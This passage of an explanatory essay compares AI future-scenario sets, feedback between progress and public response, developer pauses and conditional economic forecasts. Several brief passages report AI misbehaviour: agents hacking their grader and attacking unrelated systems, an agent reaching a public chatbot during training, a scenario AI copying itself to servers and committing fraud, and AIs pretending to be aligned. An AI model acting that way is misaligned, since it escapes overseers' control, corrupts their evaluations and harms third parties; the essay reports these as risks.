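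In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee keeps using the AI system because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and has safer successors built. Superintelligence is still developed and stays under human control, but a very small group of people holds enormous power.

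Both endings share the same history before October 2027, so the fork isolates the committee's decision unusually well. The AI systems soon differ too, but only because of what the committee chose. Readers can't compare alternatives to earlier decisions, when there might have been more options, or to decisions by anyone outside the committee.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has a fork in each of its five scenarios, but most of the forks concern something other than society's response.

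| Scenario | When it forks | What differs between the endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Mid-2027 | A huge training run disappoints, or it succeeds and criminals soon have similar AI |
| Big AI | Early 2027 | The US restricts powerful open models and Europe builds its own, or the restriction reaches abroad and Europe stays dependent |
| Diplomacy | Early 2029 | Researchers learn to detect deception by AI, or new designs make AI harder to understand |
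| Arms race | Mid-2028 | China invades Taiwan, or it blockades the island and the US makes concessions |
| Take-off | Early 2030 | AI systems continue to act broadly in people's interests, or they turn out to have been pretending |

Big AI and Arms race are the only scenarios whose outcomes depend mainly on what governments do. In Take-off, the people of 2030 have made the same choices in both endings, and their fate depends on what their AI systems were like all along. The story is a good warning against trusting AI just because it behaves well, but it offers no policies to compare. AI is already running entire organisations by the time the two endings diverge.

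Comparing Diplomacy with Arms race is more useful. In both scenarios, the computing power for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 3.25 a year, and AI's ability to do AI research follows the same path until 2027. Governments then cooperate in Diplomacy and compete in Arms race, but much of this difference comes from an accident that happens only in Diplomacy. An AI system called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly by fraud, before anyone stops it, and the public alarm pushes governments to cooperate. The comparison therefore can't show whether governments would cooperate without a scare.

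Society's response has a small part in these scenarios because of how the researchers chose their variables. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 variables and kept nine that it considered important and reasonably independent of one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The researchers left out rapid uptake of AI and large job losses as "downstream", or mostly the result of other variables, and public backlash as "upstream", or mostly a cause of them. They kept an international safety agreement and rivalry between the US and China, so most of the response that remains in the scenarios comes from powerful governments.

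The assumption that uptake follows from capability and competition is similar to the UK's assumption about adoption, but it has a larger effect. The UK scenarios include scores for adoption, so a planner can see which combinations are missing. When a scenario treats uptake as automatic, planners are unlikely to ask what happens if it doesn't occur.

The researchers also removed some futures they found plausible. They left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A government considering a ban on open models needs to examine that combination to see what benefits the ban would remove if the feared harm never came. The closest scenario is "A bright winter", the milder ending of Plateau, in which open models keep AI cheap and large organisations have good defences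 against cybercrime.

### Starting from a desired future

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two futures that it presents as desirable and realistic. In Tool AI, people get many of the hoped-for benefits of AGI from controllable and often narrow systems, without pursuing too much general or independent intelligence. In d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, people speed up technologies that protect them and spread power. Tool AI therefore treats the path of capabilities as partly a choice, while the UK government and the World Economic Forum treat it as outside their readers' control.

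A desired future is a good starting point for backcasting, in which the planner describes a goal and works back to the present to find out what has to happen first. The Government Office for Science also recommends backcasting as a use for its own scenarios. Suppose a research funder wants narrow AI systems to be designing new antibiotics by 2030. The systems would need to be trained by 2029 on laboratory data that nobody has yet collected, so the funder might have to start paying for experiments in 2027. Disaster scenarios are less helpful here because they show what to avoid and leave the reader to work out what to build.

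The main difficulty is that the goal already includes society's response. The funder can pay for experiments but cannot stop developers elsewhere from building general-purpose agents. Because things go well in both scenarios, the funder cannot use them to judge what the experiments would be worth if developers built such agents anyway. It would have to add a scenario it doesn't want, in which developers do build them, to find out whether the data would still be valuable or a general system would make the whole programme unnecessary.

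The Foresight Institute invited outsiders to question its optimism. It turned milestones from both futures into Metaculus forecasting questions that are open until 2030, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. If forecasters thought an early milestone very unlikely, a planner could look for another route to the same goal before spending much money on the original one.

### A test for any scenario set

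Anyone choosing a scenario set can ask two questions about it:

1. Does the response vary while capability stays fixed?
2. Does capability vary while the response stays fixed?

The office-work grid passes on both counts, but most published sets do not.

| Scenario set | Response varies, capability fixed | Capability varies, response fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Yes, at two of the three capability levels, but other conditions change too | No, though Transformation Economy and Take-Off have similar adoption and cooperation |
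| World Economic Forum | Yes, but policy and competition change too | Yes, with the same problem |
| AI 2027 | Yes, for one decision | No |
| Centre for Future Generations | Mainly in two of the five forks | In one fork, Plateau |
| Foresight Institute | No | No |

Using several sets together fills some of these gaps, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an assumption that several sets share may have come from the same people. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD scenarios, contributed to both the UK set and the Centre for Future Generations' set. The centre also used AI 2027's estimates of computing power and consulted two members of the AI Futures Project. Anton Korinek advised on both the UK scenarios and Tool AI.

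When a set of scenarios fails one of the tests, planners can often repair it by copying the nearest scenario and changing one thing. Take-Off, for instance, is the only UK scenario with the highest level of capability, and it scores 1 for both security and cooperation. Countries in that scenario are also in an arms race and ignore warnings, so it can't show how much of the danger comes from capability alone. Readers could easily conclude from it that extremely capable AI is bound to escape control.

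To find out, a planner could keep capability at 5, raise cooperation from 1 to 5, and rewrite the rest of the story to fit. The Government Office for Science itself notes that very capable AI might lead countries to cooperate. The planner would have to explain who proposes an agreement, how each side checks that the other is keeping it, and whether they can finish negotiating before the systems improve again. If no version of the story is believable, the planner has a reason to work on verification before such systems exist.

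## When the response changes the trend

The office-work grid lets a planner pair any trajectory with any response. The strongest objection is that the two axes are not independent. Fast progress can alarm people into taking actions that slow it down. The cell for acceleration in a prepared country may then describe a future that would not last long. The formula for the effect of preparing has a similar problem, because some responses would change the trajectory.

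Some responses affect the trajectory of AI capabilities more than others. Trainee subsidies and income support hardly affect what AI developers can build, so the grid works well for them. But a cap on computing power is meant to change the trajectory, so a planner who tests it on a fixed trajectory has assumed from the start that it fails.

Such feedback is easy to overlook. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) lists hidden feedback as one reason experts' predictions about AI tend to fare poorly.

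### Local votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. At least 33 places voted to keep them out, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) describes measures that limit the size of the buildings, require public hearings or ban data centres completely.

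New York enacted the first statewide moratorium in July, and the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals in a single week of September, according to ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’*. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts 173 new US moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025.

The bans have affected construction much less than these numbers suggest. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by the bans at 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives a far higher figure of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed in three months, probably in part because it counts all local opposition and not only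 formal bans. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, even though that quarter included June's burst of moratoriums. Many of the bans may be in places where nobody had planned to build a data centre.

Losing 2.3 of 38 gigawatts removes about 6% of the new capacity. If training compute keeps quadrupling every year, developers would make up that shortfall in about 16 days. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned US data centres. A shortfall of that size would take about five months to make up. These rough calculations assume that the loss happens once and that it reduces training compute by the same percentage as new capacity. If the loss recurred every year, it would lower the growth rate.

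Developers can also build elsewhere. The day after the November elections, Alphabet announced a $15 billion data centre programme in Malaysia. Sunnucks quotes a consultant who expects data centres for training models to move abroad more readily than those serving American users, which have to stay close to the users. If so, American bans could do more to make AI expensive to use in the US than to slow progress in its capabilities.

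### Export controls and investors

Export controls on chips affect the trajectory more directly, though mainly China's. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills that would strengthen US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He argues that slowing Chinese developers would let the US regulate its own without China overtaking them, which would also make it easier for American developers to slow down. The controls might not work for long, because they give China's government a reason to spend more on making its own chips. The three bills are still only proposals, so they can't yet explain any change in the trend.

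Construction delays could also deter the investors whose money the trend depends on. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, warns that companies could end up with more chips than working data centres to put them in. Goldman Sachs thinks only half of the planned capacity may be built in the near term. But workers, gas turbines and grid connections are also scarce, so a planner who blamed public opposition for the entire shortfall would greatly overstate the effect of society's response.

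So far investors have not withdrawn, and construction continues. The National reported that Anthropic's shares were trading about 8% higher on the day the company announced it was delaying the training of its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punish a developer for slowing down.

### How progress and incidents led to calls for rules

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing down. The models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could not have used the extra time to learn much about the dangers of stronger systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for changing that view. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving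 OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

Others responded in the same month. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links OpenAI's September pause to a series of safety incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

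ITPro identifies the rising cost of electricity as the biggest influence on public opposition to data centres, followed by water use in dry areas. Both depend on how much developers build, regardless of what the systems inside can do. A forecast of the public's response based only on capability scores would miss these causes.

Faster progress can also provoke a response that speeds it up further, so planners can't assume that society's response will always slow it down. OpenAI observes that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security and competitiveness, which gives governments a reason to support their own developers. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead leads other companies to race too.

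### What developers have done and what they propose

Developers have already slowed some of their own work. Besides OpenAI's pause, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Anthropic is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research on making the next one more capable.

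The larger measures are proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause but calls for a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Developers would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for these thresholds.

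Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the first test to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki made a similar proposal a week earlier without specifying what developers would have to achieve or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have a bill to ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

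Amodei's waiting period could slow the trend considerably. Suppose that each generation of models doubles the task time horizon, takes four months to build and depends entirely on help from the previous generation. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. In the earlier calculation for the end of 2029, doubling every four months gave a horizon of 35,000 hours, while doubling every seven months gave 1,140. The true effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models and their own staff during the wait. Even so, a grid with this law as a column and "doubling every four months" as a row would include a combination that the law is meant to prevent.

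### A two-period example

A small example shows how large the error from ignoring feedback can be. Divide the coming years into two periods, in each of which AI progress is either fast or slow, with a strong or weak response in between. All the probabilities are invented:

- Progress in period 1 is fast with probability 0.6.
- A strong response follows fast progress with probability 0.5 and slow progress with probability 0.1.
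- Progress in period 2 is fast with probability 0.3 after a strong response and 0.8 after a weak one.

The total probability of a strong response is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

and the total probability of fast progress in period 2 is

0.34 × 0.3 + 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.63

A planner who treats the two as independent multiplies them and gets 0.34 × 0.63, or about 21%, for a strong response together with fast progress in period 2. The correct figure is 0.34 × 0.3, or about 10%. The same mistake affects every combination:

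| Combination | Correct | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong response, then fast progress | 10% | 21% |
| Strong response, then slow progress | 24% | 13% |
| Weak response, then fast progress | 53% | 42% |
| Weak response, then slow progress | 13% | 24% |

About 88% of strong responses follow fast progress in period 1, and progress is usually slow afterward. A grid that gives each future a single trajectory label can't show this order.

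In the example, the probability of a fast second period is 55% after a fast first period and 75% after a slow one, because a slow start alarms fewer people. This might surprise a forecaster who extrapolates trends. Real progress may not behave this way. The example leaves out any direct link between the two periods, such as better AI speeding up the next round of research, which could outweigh the effect of the response.

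### Building feedback into a scenario set

The easiest remedy is to check pairs of values for consistency, as in morphological analysis. This works best if planners also write down why each trajectory happens. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a workshop that the Canadian government co-hosted in March 2025. Their "plateau" could result from policy decisions, and combining that version with a weak response would make no sense. They suggest that a "stall" could follow a major global cyber event, and they recommend promoting adoption in that scenario. But a public that had just lived through such an event would be hard to persuade. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention that Americans turned against nuclear energy after the accident at Three Mile Island.

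A consistency check can only keep or remove a combination, but feedback usually makes a combination less likely without making it impossible. In the two-period example, removing "strong response, then fast progress" would discard a future with a one-in-ten chance, while keeping it would leave the planner with no estimate of how likely it is. The check also has to include dates, because a strong response and fast progress conflict only if the response comes first.

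Planners can deal with the problem of dates by writing each scenario as a storyline with a date for every move. For the events of 2026, the storyline would be that progress speeds up in the summer, agents attack outside systems, OpenAI pauses training in September, and Anthropic postpones training from November to January. The next entry has at least two versions, because Anthropic may start training in January or extend the delay.

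If each quarter can have a strong or weak response and fast or slow progress, there are four possibilities per quarter and 256 paths in a single year. *AI 2027* avoids this multiplication by following one path until it splits in two near the end. It also specifies how every government and company reacts, and any such choice is a guess about the feedback.

In a role-play exercise, other people supply those reactions. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible AI technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out all the results together, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard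 and cyber power. The next turn starts from the new situation, so the response and the path of capabilities keep changing each other.

The organisers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. They report that races to build advanced AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Agreements between teams were a recurring theme, as were challenges to whether they would hold. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the path of AI.

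These findings come from the reflections of three senior facilitators, not from a comparison of recorded results. The game also starts from race-like conditions and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so its facilitators were unlikely to conclude that races are harmless.

Running the same game many times and changing only the speed of progress would be more informative. If teams adopted strict limits in 10 of 20 fast games and 2 of 20 slow ones, planners could estimate the two probabilities in the two-period example as 0.5 and 0.1. These estimates would describe how players behave, though, and real ministers might act differently because they face voters.

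### When a published scenario changes the future

A scenario that many people read can help to cause or prevent what it describes. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet is meant to be self-defeating, since it is part of an argument for slowing down to prevent such an event. A story in which a rival country is about to win the race to superintelligence could be self-fulfilling. If a government believes the story, it may speed up its own programme, and the rival would then have a real race to respond to.

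The two-period example shows how large this effect might be. If a frightening scenario raised the chance of a strong response to fast progress from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of fast progress in period 2 would fall from 63% to 57%. If a story about a race lowered that chance to 0.3, the probability would rise to 69%. Publishing either story alongside a forecast of 63% would therefore make the forecast wrong.

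Very little evidence exists on how often a response changes the trend. Avin suggests, without measuring the effect, that beliefs about AI might affect its future, and values surveys of experts partly as a record of those beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the game's effect on its players to later work.

In the clearest recent case, Amodei mentioned in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude had helped it develop faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, and Mynavi News attributes the fall to the essay. Other news may have contributed, and investors were reacting to a report of what one company was already doing, not to a scenario. Still, if a few sentences can move share prices within hours, a widely read scenario could plausibly affect how much money developers can raise.

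Researchers could test whether scenarios influence officials by giving half of a group a scenario about a race and the other half one about cooperation, then asking everyone to choose between the same policies. Without evidence of this kind, nobody can tell whether a disaster didn't happen because it was never likely or because the warning worked. A company that keeps its scenarios private can mostly ignore the problem, but a government that publishes a story about an arms race should consider how its rivals will respond to it.

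## Conditional forecasts: putting numbers on the branches

A legislature deciding whether to pay for trainee posts needs more than a grid of possible outcomes, because the value of the scheme depends on how likely each outcome is. Forecasters can fill this gap by stating how probable each scenario is and what they expect if it happens. The overall forecast is then

E[Y] = Σ P(s) × E[Y | s]

where P(s) is the probability of scenario s and E[Y | s] is the expected outcome in that scenario. The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, or their probabilities won't add up to one.

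The calculation for the office-work grid also requires the chance that the government prepares on each trajectory. The probabilities below are invented. Preparation becomes more likely as progress gets faster, on the assumption that fast progress alarms legislators.

| Trajectory | Probability | Chance of preparing | Expected vacancies in 2030 (2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 30% | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 75 = 81 |
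| Continue | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 60 = 72.5 |
| Accelerate | 40% | 60% | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36 |

The overall forecast is 0.1 × 81 + 0.5 × 72.5 + 0.4 × 36, or about 59. That number is reasonable for a budget, but a college that planned its intake around it would be badly prepared for the 40% chance that vacancies fall to 40 or below.

### A survey built on three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this method to find out how people expect AI to affect the US economy. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

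Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes them as leading economists, but only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit.

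Everyone read descriptions of three scenarios for the end of 2030 and estimated the chance that a panel of experts would choose each as the best match for reality.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | 38.6% | 2.0% |
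| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance software engineer; years of research in months or days; running companies as well as highly competent chief executives | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating AI could delay its use. An ability counted only if an AI system had it as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. The survey therefore specified the path of capabilities in each scenario but left society's response open. An economist who forecast 3.3% growth in the rapid scenario had averaged, at least implicitly, over quick and slow adoption and over good and bad policy.

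Combining the economists' numbers gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

The economists also forecast growth directly, without assuming any scenario, and their median answer was 2.5% too.

The match is reassuring but not guaranteed, because the growth figures are medians and the formula holds only for averages. If there is a 60% chance of 2% growth and a 40% chance of 6% growth, the average is 3.6%, but the median is 2% because more than half of the probability is there. Taking medians across people can also cause a mismatch, since the person with the median forecast for one scenario may be far from the median for another. For AI experts' forecasts of growth around 2050, the formula gives 3.7%, while their direct forecast was 3.0%.

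Medians must still obey a weaker rule, which is that the overall forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. The researchers asked experts and superforecasters who broke this rule to reconsider, and excluded any answers that still broke it. They also checked whether the total implied by the scenarios matched the direct forecast, but this test was very loose. It flagged an answer only if the two differed by more than five times the direct forecast, so someone who forecast 2.5% directly could have had scenarios that implied 14% without being flagged.

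### Changing the probabilities

A planner can replace the scenario probabilities and keep the growth forecasts, which is useful because AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. In the slow scenario, for example, AI can do only about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Claude Opus 4.6, released as the survey was closing, already had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, though on METR's clearly specified tasks and not on freelance jobs. A planner who now gave the slow scenario 10%, the moderate one 40% and the rapid one 50% would get

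0.10 × 2.0 + 0.40 × 2.6 + 0.50 × 3.3 ≈ 2.9%

So even raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

There is some evidence that economists' answers behave this way too. Karger and colleagues compare their results with those of another expert panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, against 10% in the main survey, but the median growth forecast was the same 2.5%. (The panels recruited different economists, so the later date may not be the reason for the higher probability.)

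Mismatched dates may be part of the explanation. The growth forecasts cover the five years up to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of that year. In the rapid scenario, the most capable systems might arrive after the forecast period ends. The first of the five years was also nearly over when the survey opened.

### What rapid progress would mean by 2050

The forecasts for 2050 allow much more time for AI to affect the economy. These are the economists' medians:

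| US measure | Recent value | 2050, no scenario assumed | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in GDP (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Share of business output paid to workers | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

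Karger and colleagues calculate that an extra point of annual growth over 25 years would make the economy of 2050 about a quarter larger in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast. But the country has had similar growth and concentration of wealth before. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last owned 80% of the wealth in the late 1930s. AI experts expected faster growth of 5.3% in the rapid scenario, which is still far below the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

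There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In the rapid scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists' 80% interval is 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. Without weighting, the median for the labour force share in that scenario would be 58% instead of 55%, so the result depends heavily on the answers of relatively few experienced and North American economists. The researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, though they warn that the two scenarios could differ in other ways.

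Economists expected adoption to lag well behind capabilities. Their median forecast was that 8% of working hours would involve generative AI at the start of 2030 in the slow scenario and 24% in the rapid one, where AI could outperform every freelance software engineer. The St. Louis Fed estimated the share at between 1.3% and 5.4% in late 2024. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did.

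### Forecasts for six policies

Karger and colleagues also asked what each of six policies would do if the US introduced it, and none of the others, by the end of 2026. The table shows economists' median forecasts of the effects in 2030, in percentage points. In each pair, the number before the slash is the forecast with no scenario specified, and the number after it is the forecast under rapid progress.

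| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on labour force participation | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 72% |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI: federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 56% |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37% |
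| Computing tax: $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31% |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 14% |

The economists considered more than the two measures when deciding which policies to support. They expected the job guarantee to bring the most people into the labour force, but it was the least popular policy of the six, and many doubted that the jobs would be productive. Unemployment insurance was popular although they forecast that it would have no effect on either measure, partly because some economists valued it as a social stabiliser.

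A policy like the Manhattan Project can change what happens within a scenario or how likely the scenario is. If federal spending on the project moved six percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid, it would add 0.06 × (3.3 − 2.0), or about 0.08 points, to expected growth. A forecast that assumes rapid progress excludes this benefit, which might be why the forecast effect was smaller in the rapid scenario, although a difference of 0.1 between two rounded medians could easily be noise.

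### Splitting the uncertainty into four parts

When two forecasters expect different growth, they may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters. Their method has four steps:

1. They fitted a probability curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts.
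2. They had asked for all three percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. They therefore merged the slow and moderate scenarios, and worked out what each economist must believe about the merged scenario for the other answers to be consistent.
3. They pooled the economists by imagining a random draw of a scenario, then of a forecaster, then of a growth rate from that forecaster's curve.
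4. They divided the variance of the results into four parts.

The paper illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

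Their average probability of rapid progress is 25%. Four-fifths of that comes from A, so the pooled forecast for the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The pooled forecast for the merged scenario is 2.24%, or 5.36 percentage points lower.

| Source of variance | Calculation for A and B | Share for A and B | Share for economists' 2030 growth forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47 | 8% | 78.7% |
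| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 ≈ 0.19 | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.165 × 5.36² ≈ 4.74 | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.0225 × 5.36² ≈ 0.65 | 11% | 0.3% |

In the second row, 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances of A's and B's growth forecasts in the two scenarios. In the third, 0.165 is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress. In the last, 0.0225 is the variance of p across the two forecasters.

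For A and B, nearly all the variance comes from not knowing which scenario will happen, whereas the real economists would still face about 95% of the variance in growth even if they knew for certain whether progress would be rapid. Some of that remaining variance comes from uncertainty about society's response to AI, but it also comes from recessions, trade wars, immigration and everything else that affects growth.

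The economists disagreed about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half of them giving it anything from 17% to 60%. This disagreement accounts for only 0.3% of the variance because the calculation multiplies it by the square of the gap in growth between scenarios, and the economists expected only slightly faster growth in the rapid scenario. If the gap were five times as large and nothing else changed, this part of the variance would be 25 times as large.

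Disagreement about effects matters more over longer periods. For labour force participation, it accounts for 12% of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030 and 40% for 2050. Among AI experts the figure for 2050 is 62%.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, growth forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how fast capabilities will improve. They disagree much less about how fast AI will spread or how well it can substitute for human services.

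Both conclusions could be right about different groups of people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out people with the most extreme expectations about capabilities, some of whom work in the AI industry. Someone who expects AI to automate nearly all research and production may forecast explosive growth, and an economist asked to imagine the same AI might agree. The survey's rapid scenario does not go that far. The survey is therefore good evidence about why economists disagree with each other, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with the heads of AI companies.

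The scenarios also bundle many abilities together. One economist might picture rapid progress as brilliant software and clumsy robots, while another pictures robots that can do any factory job. If they forecast different growth, the method counts this as disagreement about economics, even though they are imagining different AI. The same happens if one expects AI to barely reach the rapid scenario and the other expects it to go far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think the problem is limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

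Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, since it hides disagreement about which of the two will happen, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. The economists' probabilities for slow progress have a standard deviation of perhaps 0.3, and the two growth forecasts are 0.6 points apart. The hidden disagreement would contribute about (0.3 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.03 to a total variance of 2.2, or between 1% and 2%. That is several times the reported 0.3% but far below 16%.

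The researchers also had to discard some incoherent answers. A person who gives a 40% chance to a scenario with 8% growth can't also be almost certain that growth will be between 3% and 5%. In such cases the formula gives the merged scenario a negative variance, which is impossible. The share of economists' answers that were incoherent is 11% to 21% in the paper's text, depending on the question, but about 6% to 16% in its detailed results. Some of the incoherence may come from the fitted curves rather than from muddled beliefs. The discarded answers probably include some from people who expected rapid progress to change the economy most, because a wide gap between scenarios makes this kind of inconsistency more likely. Leaving them out could make the choice of scenario look less important than it is.

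None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the result for economists. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median chance predicted overall growth of 2.6% up to 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

### Conditional questions on forecasting sites

Anyone can collect conditional forecasts without running an eight-hour survey. On Metaculus, a conditional pair combines two questions, such as whether Congress will pass a law on AI licensing by 2028 and whether US unemployment will exceed 8% in 2030. Forecasters give one probability of high unemployment if the law passes and another if it doesn't. Once Congress passes the law or the deadline goes by, the site annuls the forecasts for the branch that didn't happen. Prediction markets can similarly cancel trades and refund traders if the condition fails.

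Forecasters on these sites can change their answers as new evidence appears, while Karger and colleagues' results are fixed at the winter of 2025–26. The sites also need conditions that someone can verify, which favours simple events such as the passing of a law. The survey's rapid scenario is closer to what planners want to know, but someone would have to convene a panel in 2030 to decide whether it had happened. If AI were superb at software but poor at housework, the panel might reasonably choose the moderate scenario. The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario would then not be tested, even though much of what the forecasters had in mind had come true.

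### Scoring the branch that happens

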